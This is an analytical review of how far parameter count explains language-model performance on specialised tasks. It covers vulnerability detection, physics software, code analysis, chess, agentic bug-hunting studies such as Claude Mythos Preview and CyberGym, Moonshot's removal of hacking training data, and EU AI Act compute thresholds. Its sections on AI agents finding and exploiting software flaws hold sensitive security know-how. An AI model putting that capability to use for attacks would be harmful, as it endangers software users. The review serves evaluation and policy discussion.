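In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) froze a 7-billion-parameter model and trained a small network on the vectors from its intermediate layers to detect vulnerable functions. In the deeper layers, the component that separates vulnerable from harmless functions made up less than 5% of the vectors' magnitude, which may be why a classifier at the last layer misses it. They report that their detector beat fine-tuned models with 34 billion parameters. Their headline gains of over 300% are relative improvements in a correlation score that can start close to zero, so the gains sound larger than they are.

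*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also trains small components on top of frozen models. The detector built on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was 2.3 points more accurate than the one built on the 6.7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 3.4 points less accurate than the best detector, which used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. But all the detectors also received explanations written by GPT-5.4, so a much larger model had already done part of the analysis.

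Prompted large models can do well on other test sets. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) tested leading models from the first half of the year on 150 code samples, 78 of them vulnerable. Codex 5.3 was right on 83.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 81.3% and GPT-5.4 on 70.7%. A specialised model, SuperIntel Defense-LLM, led with 87.3%. The paper argues for specialised models, but this one's lead over Codex was six samples. The difference in output length was clearer, with the specialised model averaging 218 tokens per sample and Claude Opus 4.7 averaging 3,261.

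## Size and scores on other specialised tasks

Mislabelled functions in the vulnerability tests may have hidden a benefit of model size, so it helps to look at tasks whose answers are easier to check.

### Score against size across 34 models

Physicists simulate particle collisions with programs such as MadGraph, which accept input only in an exact format. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2*, Singh and Vempati (2026) tested how well language models can operate such software. They did no fine-tuning. They gave 28 tasks, such as writing input files and diagnosing a failed run from its log, to 42 deployments. A deployment is a model run in a particular way, for example on a local computer or through a company's interface. Each deployment answered each task once, and a program scored the answer from 0 to 1 by fixed rules. Average scores ranged from 0.277 to 0.945.

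Developers have published the size of 34 of these deployments, from 0.27 billion to 675 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally scored higher. The Spearman correlation, which compares the ranking by size with the ranking by score, was 0.74. A value of 1 would mean that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 that they are unrelated. Yet the five models listed at 14 billion parameters had very different scores:

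| Model with 14 billion parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.815 |
| Phi-4 | 0.718 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.684 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 0.336 |

The sizes span a factor of 2,500, and much of the correlation comes from the smallest models, which scored badly. Among the 17 deployments with at least 20 billion parameters, the correlation is only about 0.2, which is too low to distinguish from zero with so few models. The largest of these, Mistral Large 3 with 675 billion parameters, scored 0.771, while the smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, scored 0.840.

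Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too, such as release date. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.712 at 12 billion parameters, and the newer Gemma 4 scored 0.753 at the same size. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 also outscored the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, by 0.689 to 0.603. When Singh and Vempati ran ten of the deployments five times each, a model's average score typically varied by about 0.013, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. However, Llama 3.1 scored slightly lower than Llama 3 at 8 billion parameters, so newer models do not always score higher.

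Later training can affect scores even more. Microsoft trained Phi-4 further to write out its reasoning, and the resulting model, Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scores less than half as high as Phi-4. Many tasks asked for an answer in JSON, a standard format for labelled data fields, and the model often wrote an explanation without any JSON that the scoring program could read. The deployments also had limits of 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so a model that reasons at length may have run out of tokens.

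The pre-training data differ as well. Qwen2.5-Coder is a code model and Qwen3 a general one, but Qwen3 is also newer, so comparing their scores does not separate the effect of training data from that of release date. The way a model is run can also change its score: Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.782 on the researchers' own computer and 0.812 through an online service. Singh and Vempati did not control for any of these factors and describe the link between size and score as observational.

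### Changing the form of the answer

Five of the physics requests came in two versions. In one, the model had to write the program's own commands. In the other, it only had to fill in named fields, such as the particles and the beam energy, and ordinary software then wrote the commands. The physics was the same, but the pass rates were very different:

| Deployments | Passes writing commands | Passes filling in fields |
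|---|---|---|
| 25 with fewer than 50 billion parameters | 2 of 125 | 81 of 125 |
| 9 with 50 billion or more | 7 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| 8 of undisclosed size | 12 of 40 | 38 of 40 |

The larger models led in both versions, but their lead in average score shrank from 0.24 to 0.11. Eleven deployments, including the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, went from no passes to five out of five. Much of the smaller models' apparent lack of ability was therefore difficulty with exact syntax.

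The comparison somewhat favours the second version. Its prompts listed the required fields, which may have helped the models include them. The scoring program also ignored formatting marks around the fields but failed commands that contained such marks. Singh and Vempati rescored 17 of the deployments with the same tolerance for both versions, and the second still had 72 passes out of 85, compared with 11 for the first.

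### Small fine-tuned models against large prompted ones

Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Skills*, set up a contest much like the 2023 vulnerability comparison, but on four code-analysis tasks. Besides vulnerability detection on Devign, they used these three:

- **Clone detection:** deciding whether two Java methods do the same thing.
- **Flaky tests:** deciding whether a software test passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code.
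- **Code search:** finding the piece of code that fits a written description. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the right piece comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

One study compared four fine-tuned models of 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters that were prompted without solved examples.

| Task | Measure | Fine-tuned, up to 1.5 billion | Best prompted, up to 34 billion |
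|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | F1 | 93–94% | 59% |
| Flaky tests | F1 | 71–72% | 38% |
| Code search | mean reciprocal rank | 30–40% | 20% |
| Vulnerability detection | accuracy | 61–64% | 49% |

The small models did much better in every comparison, but the design leaves the same gap as the 2023 study, because Akli and colleagues fine-tuned only small models and prompted only large ones. Their graphics cards had 46 gigabytes of memory, too little to fully fine-tune anything much larger. They used one plain prompt per task. In code search, the prompted models only reordered candidates from an earlier search, so they could not find the right piece of code if that search had missed it.

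A fairer test of size is to compare the fine-tuned models with one another. These are their results after training on one task at a time:

| Model | Parameters | Clones, full fine-tuning | Flaky tests, full fine-tuning | Search, full fine-tuning | Search, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 94.3% | 73.9% | 33.5% | 37.3% |
| CodeT5+ | 770 million | 94.7% | 69.6% | 35.4% | 37.7% |
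| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 93.1% | 66.4% | 27.9% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 billion | 94.2% | 67.9% | 29.8% | 39.8% |

On clone detection, a twelvefold difference in size had no visible effect. On flaky tests, the smallest model did best. On code search, the ranking depended on the training method. The two largest models came last with full fine-tuning but first with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Akli and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-Coder lost more of its pretrained knowledge than the others during full fine-tuning because every model trained with the same learning rate. If so, the larger models started out with more useful knowledge for search, and full fine-tuning damaged it.

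Akli and colleagues also trained one small set of added weights on all four tasks at once. Scores fell by about 1.4 points on clone detection and rose slightly on flaky-test detection, but fell by 7 to 11 points on code search. A small specialised model can therefore use one set of added weights for several tasks if the tasks are similar enough.

### Sorting the texts around software

Besides code, developers write texts such as bug reports, requirements and forum posts. *SELU* (Peña and Herbold, 2025) collects 22 tasks on such texts. Some are simple, such as deciding whether a report describes a bug. Others depend on local habits, such as guessing why moderators closed a forum question or how much effort a team expects a job to take.

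They fine-tuned 22 open models of 60 million to 7 billion parameters and prompted two larger commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without three solved examples. The ranking covers the 20 tasks that every model could attempt. For classification, the score is the F1 for each label, averaged over the labels. For the effort estimates, it comes from the percentage error. Here is part of the ranking:

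| Model | Parameters | Method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 1.5 billion | fine-tuned | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | fine-tuned | 0.747 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | fine-tuned | 0.734 |
| BERT base | 110 million | fine-tuned | 0.716 |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | fine-tuned | 0.714 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | fine-tuned | 0.714 |
| Word weights with decision trees | none | trained from scratch | 0.645 |
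| GPT-4o | undisclosed | three examples | 0.601 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | undisclosed | three examples | 0.592 |

CodeBERT and CodeLlama tied, although CodeLlama has 56 times as many parameters. The best model was a GPT-2 from 2019. Within the GPT-2 family, the score rose steadily with size, but only by 0.021 over a thirteenfold increase. The type of task mattered far more than size. After fine-tuning, general-purpose models averaged 0.806 on yes-or-no questions and 0.575 on tasks where a text can have several labels.

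Some of the larger models probably did worse than they could have. BERT large has three times the parameters of BERT base but scored only 0.626, and Peña and Herbold suspect that it needed different training settings. They trained each model once, with nearly the same settings, so the study is stronger evidence that small models do well than that larger models can't do better.

The two prompted models scored lower than even decision trees that used the weighted words of each text as input. They had at most three examples of how a particular forum's moderators behave, while the fine-tuned models had hundreds or thousands. A larger model is no more likely to have learned such habits, as with Big-Vul's labelling rules.

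### More reading or more parameters

More pre-training on text about its subject might also help a small model catch up. In a follow-up, *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) assembled 18.5 billion tokens of bug reports, forum posts and research abstracts, without the code. They continued pre-training 16 models, with 108 million to 7.2 billion parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens of this text, then fine-tuned them on the same 20 tasks.

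The average gain was 1.9 points. Most of it came from BERT large, RoBERTa large and the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder2, which had all started with poor scores. The other 13 models gained about half a point on average. Peña and Herbold think the models had little left to learn because they had probably already seen much of this public text.

Twelve of the models, when trained from scratch on the software texts alone, scored 9.4 points lower on average than their published versions. Two large encoders barely learned anything, and without them the average gap is about 3.5 points.

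The from-scratch runs show how little parameters are worth without enough text. Peña and Herbold gave one set of models the same number of tokens and another the same amount of compute. With equal compute, a larger model sees fewer tokens. The last three columns give the scores on the software tasks after fine-tuning:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens at equal compute | Published version | From scratch, 3.3 billion tokens | From scratch, equal compute |
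|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 11.8 billion | 73.4% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 3.3 billion | 74.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 1.4 billion | 74.6% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2 xl | 1.6 billion | 0.7 billion | 75.5% | 70.8% | 64.3% |

Among the published versions of GPT-2, the largest scores best, but among versions trained with equal compute, scores fall as size increases. The equal-compute GPT-2 small was trained on about 95 tokens per parameter and GPT-2 xl on fewer than one, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended 20. The results come from single training runs, but the gap between small and xl is nearly eight points, and the trend fits the scaling law Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022.

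### Writing user stories from code

In all the software tasks so far, the model picks a label or ranks a list. In *Reverse Engineering User Stories from Code using Large Language Models*, Ouf, Li and colleagues (2025) instead asked models to write user stories from code. A user story is a one-sentence account of what a piece of software is for, such as "As a logistics manager, I want to find the shortest routes so that I can cut transport costs".

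Researchers took 1,750 C++ programs of up to 350 lines from programming competitions and wrote a reference story for each. Several models then wrote their own, including Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The three Llama models share an architecture and training data, so comparing them tests the effect of size much more cleanly than most comparisons do. The score measures how similar a model's story is to the reference, using the vectors that BERT assigns to their words.

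| Lines of code | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion | 8 billion, one example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 101–200 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 201–350 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Increasing the parameter count from 8 to 70 billion raised the score by about 0.03, and increasing it to 405 billion brought no further gain. On programs of more than 100 lines, the 405-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 70-billion-parameter model. Including one solved example in the prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on those longer programs by 0.04, enough to pass the 70-billion-parameter model.

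Ouf and colleagues did not give the larger Llama models an example, so the last column doesn't show that an example makes up for smaller size. When they asked the 70-billion-parameter model to reason through the code step by step, it scored 0.83 on programs of 101 to 200 lines, higher than the small model did with an example.

The measure is also coarse. In a check on pairs of stories with different meanings, the average similarity was still 0.60, so all the scores in the table fall in a narrow band. The measure rewards wording close to the reference, and an example shows the model that wording. The 405-billion-parameter model may have written good stories in different words. A competition program also has no real user, so the references are partly guesses about what somebody might want it for.

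### Chess

Chess often comes up in arguments about model size because it has clear rules, a huge number of recorded games and small specialist models. Two cases from October 2026 show how much a model's performance depends on its training data.

Marcus (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared three models that imitate human players. The test used positions from games on the website Lichess in September 2026, a month after the training data of the most recent model ended. One set contained 30,000 positions drawn at random from all rated games, and another contained 28,000 from blitz games, which last a few minutes each. Each model gave a probability for every legal move, and Marcus compared these with the move the human had played. The grades, on Marcus's own scale of 0 to 100, cover this and four other abilities:

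| Ability | Maia-3, 79 million | Chessbook-1, 199 million | Allie 2.0, 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves | 85 | 96 | 99 |
| Predicting who wins | 80 | 97 | 99 |
| Playing when short of time | 57 | 84 | 99 |
| Playing at the right strength | 56 | 81 | 48 |
| Predicting thinking time | not possible | 98 | 73 |

The largest model led on three of the five abilities, but on two of those it beat a model with 28 times fewer parameters by only two or three points. Maia-3's data would lead one to expect its poor grade for playing when short of time, whatever its size. It trained only on blitz games up to July 2025 and does not receive the players' clock times, while a third of the random positions came from bullet games, which are even faster. Marcus built Chessbook-1 and chose the five abilities, so its strong results on the last two partly reflect what it was designed to do.

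The second case is Queen, a language model with 4 billion parameters from Princeton. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), it plays at an Elo rating of 2697, which is grandmaster level, and explains its moves in words. It contains a network from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, and that network alone rates 2987. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games and rated 514. That figure is rough, because a player who loses every game could be almost any amount weaker than the opposition. Still, nearly all of Queen's playing strength comes from the engine's network and its chess training, which is not apparent from the parameter count.

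### Where a small specialist is enough

Small models did best on tasks with a fixed set of labels, short input and many labelled examples. One reason is that these tasks contain little information to store. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so the labels for the 90,102 clone-detection training pairs carry at most about 90,000 bits. UniXcoder has 125 million parameters, and about 45,000 would be enough to memorise every label at the 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter that Bojie Li cites.

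*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) makes a similar argument for adjusting only a few weights in later training, because that training usually covers a narrow subject with a small dataset. Memorising the answers would not help with new code, so the model also needs a general grasp of programs from pre-training. The results suggest that about 100 million parameters provide enough of it for these tasks.

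The number of training examples matters as much as the type of answer. On security bug reports, the fine-tuned models did worse than a prompted Gemini for projects with only a few dozen training examples.

The case for size is strongest on tasks that require rare knowledge. Schulman notes that pre-trained models keep improving with scale because there is so much written knowledge to learn, and the results on tests of obscure facts are consistent with this. A specialised model can learn such facts only if its training data contain them.

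There is fairly good evidence that larger models do better on open-ended output. Akli and colleagues left code generation out of their study because large general models already tend to beat fine-tuned ones at it. In the physics tests, the larger models had their biggest lead when they had to write the commands themselves. The user stories are a partial exception, since the gains stopped at 70 billion parameters, though the measure may have been too coarse to detect further gains.

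A model's input limit depends little on its parameter count, so long input is a weaker reason to choose a larger model than it seems. In the user-story test, all three Llama models scored 0.08 to 0.11 lower on the longest programs than on the shortest, and the largest model's score fell the most. However, the programs were at most 350 lines long and fitted easily within every model's limit, so the test shows little about input of hundreds of thousands of tokens, where a model has to connect details that are far apart.

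Detecting vulnerabilities in single functions suits a specialised model because the labels are fixed, the input is short and there are thousands of examples. Searching a whole program for flaws involves long input and few labelled examples, and the answer has to explain what is wrong and where.

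## Finding bugs in whole programs

In the 2023 comparison, a model received the text of one function and returned a label. Security teams now also give a large model a whole program and let it work as an agent, so nobody has to pick out a suspicious function first. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and ordinary software carries it out. The model then reads the result before choosing its next step.

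### How an agent searches and checks

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested a new general-purpose model in April 2026. Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to check, and repeated these steps as many times as it chose. It then either reported that it had found nothing or produced a bug report with an input that demonstrated the flaw.

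The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet a 5. The researchers then ran many copies of the model at once, giving each a different file to concentrate on so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the bug was real and important.

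The main difference from a classifier is that the agent can test its suspicion. Most of the bugs were memory errors like the one in `greet`, which a tool called AddressSanitizer detects while a program runs. If the agent's input sets off the tool, the error is real. Anthropic had earlier reported 112 bugs to the makers of Firefox, all found by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all turned out to be genuine.

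CodeBERT's precision was 7% in the 2025 test by Li and colleagues. An agent can avoid this many false positives because it discards any suspected bug that it cannot confirm.

Its recall is unknown, however, since nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real program. AddressSanitizer detects only memory errors, so confirming a flaw such as a missing permission check takes some other kind of test.

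### What a 512-token encoder cannot do

One flaw that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years. FFmpeg numbers the sections of a video frame with a 32-bit counter but records those numbers in a table with only 16 bits per entry. The counter can reach the value that the table uses to mean "no section here". To notice the problem, a reader has to connect the size of the table's entries, the table's initial value and the counter's range. An encoder with a limit of 512 tokens receives about 50 lines of C, and training cannot enable it to use lines outside that input.

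The output of a fine-tuned CodeBERT is just as restrictive, since it consists of two scores. Engineers could add scores for a fixed list of actions, such as "open the next file", but a classifier cannot write new text, such as a command or a test input. It therefore cannot run the program and use the result to revise its prediction. It could still help at the start of a search by ranking functions for an agent to examine.

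These limits come from the design of the encoder and would remain even if it had a trillion parameters. A decoder with 125 million parameters could write commands, but it would probably write bad ones. Much larger models mostly failed to write exact commands in the physics tests, though nobody had fine-tuned them for this task.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found

The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues report was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For 27 years, an attacker could have crashed an OpenBSD machine over the network. The researchers ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000, and it also found several dozen other problems. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

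Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. Researchers had long tested FFmpeg by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes, but neither the fuzzers nor human reviewers had caught the 16-year-old flaw the model found. The flaw was not severe, as Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit. In version 8.1, FFmpeg's developers fixed three of the bugs the model found.

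Anthropic reported thousands of further flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the reports by hand. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level in 98%. Anthropic sends its most severe bugs for review first, so the agreement might be lower for the rest. When the account came out, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic kept the details of the others private to protect users.

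Carlini and colleagues also compared models on roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source projects, grading the worst crash at each entry point on a five-point severity scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest grades and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two mildest grades, a handful in the next two, and ten in the most severe grade, where an attacker could take full control of the program.

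### Scores on CyberGym

The best-known public test of this kind is *CyberGym* (2025), which contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, an agent receives the code as it was before the repair, along with a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that reproduces it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* gives the scores for the two Claude models that Anthropic compared in April 2026, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives the other three, from June:

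| Model | Flaws reproduced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% | undisclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | undisclosed |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | undisclosed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | undisclosed |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | undisclosed |

OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders. Both companies have since released newer models. With 1,507 cases, chance could explain a two-point gap, so the top four are hard to rank.

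The description tells the agent what to look for, which makes the main task easier than searching a program from scratch. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), omits the description and requires agents to find the flaw, write an input that triggers it, and repair the code. It covers 920 flaws in 139 projects.

Both sets use previously reported flaws, so a model's pre-training data may include descriptions of them. Carlini and colleagues turned to undiscovered flaws partly because a model cannot have memorized them. They also found that Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

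### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released fixes for two critical flaws in the language itself. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* credits the security firm Calif with finding one of the flaws using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, with independently finding and reporting both.

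Wiz's *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaws to the way PHP handles fatal errors. When a request ends abruptly, for instance because memory runs out, PHP can leave damaged data behind, and a later request may use it. A detector that reads one function at a time would have little chance of spotting this, because the damage and its effect happen in different requests. The researchers confirmed the flaws by showing that someone without an account could run code on servers with WordPress, Drupal or Joomla, three common systems for building websites.

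The models mainly helped to prove that the bug was dangerous. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years. Tzadik and colleagues say that the hard part was proving the danger, which took a long chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could do. With frontier models, they could build a working demonstration and adapt it to other applications within hours. A large share of the benefit therefore came from the models' persistence and skill with tools, which function-level tests do not measure.

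### Small models on code already singled out

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, Stanislav Fort of the security firm AISLE argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much smaller models could do much of the same work, that the advantage lies in the system around the model, and that ability does not rise smoothly with size. Fort isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap open-weight models, most of which recovered much of the same analysis.

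The obvious objection is that Fort had already done the searching. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that Fort told the models where to look, described the flaw and gave them hints about it. Mythos Preview, by contrast, had started from a whole program.

Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noticed a second problem. The small models flagged the code in all 18 tests on flawed code, but also in 12 of 18 tests on harmless code. In a program with 10,000 functions, of which ten are flawed, a detector with those rates would flag all ten and about 6,700 others, so a reviewer would still have to check two-thirds of the program. With only 18 tests on harmless code, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%, but even 44% would mean about 4,400 false alarms.

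According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Fort thinks that because small models are cheap, many adequate ones searching everywhere will find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look. That could work if there is a cheap, reliable way to reject false alarms. Running the program does this for memory errors, but a person or a tool still has to write the input that triggers the error, and Fort's test did not ask the small models to do the whole job. The Decoder also covers a second replication and notes that neither test rules out an advantage for Mythos in building working exploits.

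In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort replied that critics were confusing these toy experiments with AISLE's real system, which he says matches and sometimes beats Mythos at finding unknown flaws in heavily checked projects such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. This is evidence for the system as a whole, but it supports the claim about small models only if the system relies mainly on them.

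AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe that the model matters little. Anthropic has the opposite interest. AISLE's marketing article *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* also cites IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which have 4 to 20 billion parameters. The largest ranked first and the smallest second, ahead of the frontier models, at matching vulnerabilities and bug tickets to the right type of weakness. That task has a fixed set of labels, and small specialized models also did well on such tasks with other kinds of software text.

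### A small specialist with a search tool

*VulnLLM-R* shows more directly what tools can add to a small model. It places a 7-billion-parameter model inside an agent that works through a large project function by function. For each function, CodeQL, a GitHub program that searches code for specified patterns, collects related functions, including those in the chain of calls leading to it. The model then uses this context to judge the function.

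In five real projects, the agent did better than CodeQL alone, the fuzzer AFL++, and two other tools that use language models. It also found 15 previously unknown flaws in current versions of software.

Without such context, the same model got at most 12% of pairs right in the test by Cichoń and Dmitruk. The two results are hard to compare because a count of discoveries doesn't include false alarms. Still, it makes sense that context would help so much, because a single function is rarely enough to confirm a flaw and CodeQL supplies some of the missing information.

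CodeQL collects the context, so the model never has to choose which files to open. This may be why 7 billion parameters are enough. But the comparison did not include an agent built on a frontier model, so it does not show how much worse a small model with good tools performs than a large one.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing hacking data

Moonshot AI's two latest large models differ greatly in security skill but have the same number of total and active parameters, which is rare. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows general pre-training.

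Moonshot AI noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. To limit misuse, it removed both before releasing the weights but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

To measure the effect, the company used its own test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

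| Model | Security material | Total parameters | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | not stated | 2.8 trillion | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, test version | kept | 2.8 trillion | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | removed | 2.8 trillion | 81% |

Leaving out the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released version still solved nearly 48 percentage points more than K3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rest of the added training, which presumably made the model better at programming and working through long tasks. Anthropic likewise attributes Mythos Preview's security skills to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently.

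The test measures how well a model exploits a flaw after a hint, which is a narrower skill than finding one in a large program. Moonshot AI also removed the material from both stages of training at once, so we can't tell from the results which stage mattered more.

### How much of the progress is due to size

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Mythos Preview is larger than Opus 4.6 or how much of its 16-point lead on CyberGym would remain at equal size. Estimates based on how well a model recalls obscure facts can be off by up to a factor of three in either direction, which is too imprecise to distinguish successive models by size. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview may differ in parameter count, training data and reinforcement learning, all of which also differed between GPT-4 and CodeBERT in 2023.

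Open models give some evidence that a very high parameter count isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* rates DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, as comparable on cybersecurity to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. The institute adds that this does not predict whether open models will match the later gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In Moonshot AI's hacking test, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of tasks, more than the released K3.1 Pro. If V4.1-Flash is about as large as V4 Flash, it did so with about a tenth as many parameters.

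The Kimi models are the clearest case because their sizes are public and equal, and in their case training accounts for a gain of 48 to 57 points. It is still unclear how well the same training would work on a much smaller model. Fort gave his small models code that he had already selected, and VulnLLM-R relied on CodeQL for its context, so neither shows that a few billion parameters are enough to run the whole search. This kind of work may well require a minimum size, but above it, most of the measurable gains in the published evidence come from training and tools.

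## Measures used in place of parameter count

Nobody can test a model on every task, so lawmakers and AI companies look for a single number that represents its general ability. EU legislators started with parameter count but rely mostly on training compute. Since November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating another measure, how well a model predicts text.

### Parameter count and compute in EU law

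The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk". Officials therefore need a way to decide which models belong in each group.

In recital 98 of the EU AI Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the legislators suggested using parameter count to identify general-purpose models. They wrote that "models with at least a billion of parameters", trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, which needs no hand-made labels, "should be considered to display significant generality". The European Commission quotes this passage in its published answers about the Act. GPT-4 qualifies and CodeBERT, with 125 million parameters, does not. This describes the two models fairly well, since GPT-4 can also write a repair for `greet`, while a fine-tuned CodeBERT can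 only return two scores. But a general model can still do badly at a particular task.

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what the Commission must consider before it designates a model as a systemic risk. The first item is "the number of parameters of the model", followed by the size or quality of the dataset and the training compute. The annex gives no figure and does not distinguish total from active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active ones.

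The EU AI Act sets a numerical threshold for systemic risk for compute, but not for parameters or data. Under *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ by the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token. SemiAnalysis estimated about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which would put it above the threshold.

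In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) also replaced the billion-parameter test with compute in its guidelines. A model now normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The two tests are not equivalent, because a billion-parameter model reaches 10²³ operations only after training on about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Llama-3 did. At Hoffmann and colleagues' ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 29 billion parameters to reach the compute threshold.

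Training compute alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers* gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train but is too narrow to count because it only plays chess or transcribes speech.

Under a recital of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of generality and capability. Legislators expected the figures to become outdated, so Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, mainly changed other parts, such as the dates for high-risk systems.

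Parameter count and training compute are both easy to keep low. A developer can stay under a parameter limit by training a smaller model on more text. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), reinforcement learning and greater efficiency as ways a strong model can end up below a compute threshold.

### Tang Jie on knowledge and intelligence

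In an August 2026 post on X, Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, criticised the use of parameter counts. *从数参数到算算力*, an article that the Chinese publication 钛媒体 labels as AI-generated, summarises his argument as "parameters are knowledge, FLOPs are intelligence". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the unit of compute.

Total parameters are like the number of books in a library, and compute is like the effort a reader puts into thinking. In Tang's example from security, a model that has memorised more published vulnerabilities has only seen more cases. To deal with a new one, it has to trace odd-looking code to the condition that triggers the flaw, then design a test and an exploit. It may have to keep track of every clue over twenty steps.

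Tang's main evidence is a comparison of two of Z.ai's own models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base and have the same total and active parameter counts. GLM-5.3 had an extra month of post-training, mostly reinforcement learning on long tasks, and scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53 for GLM-5.2.

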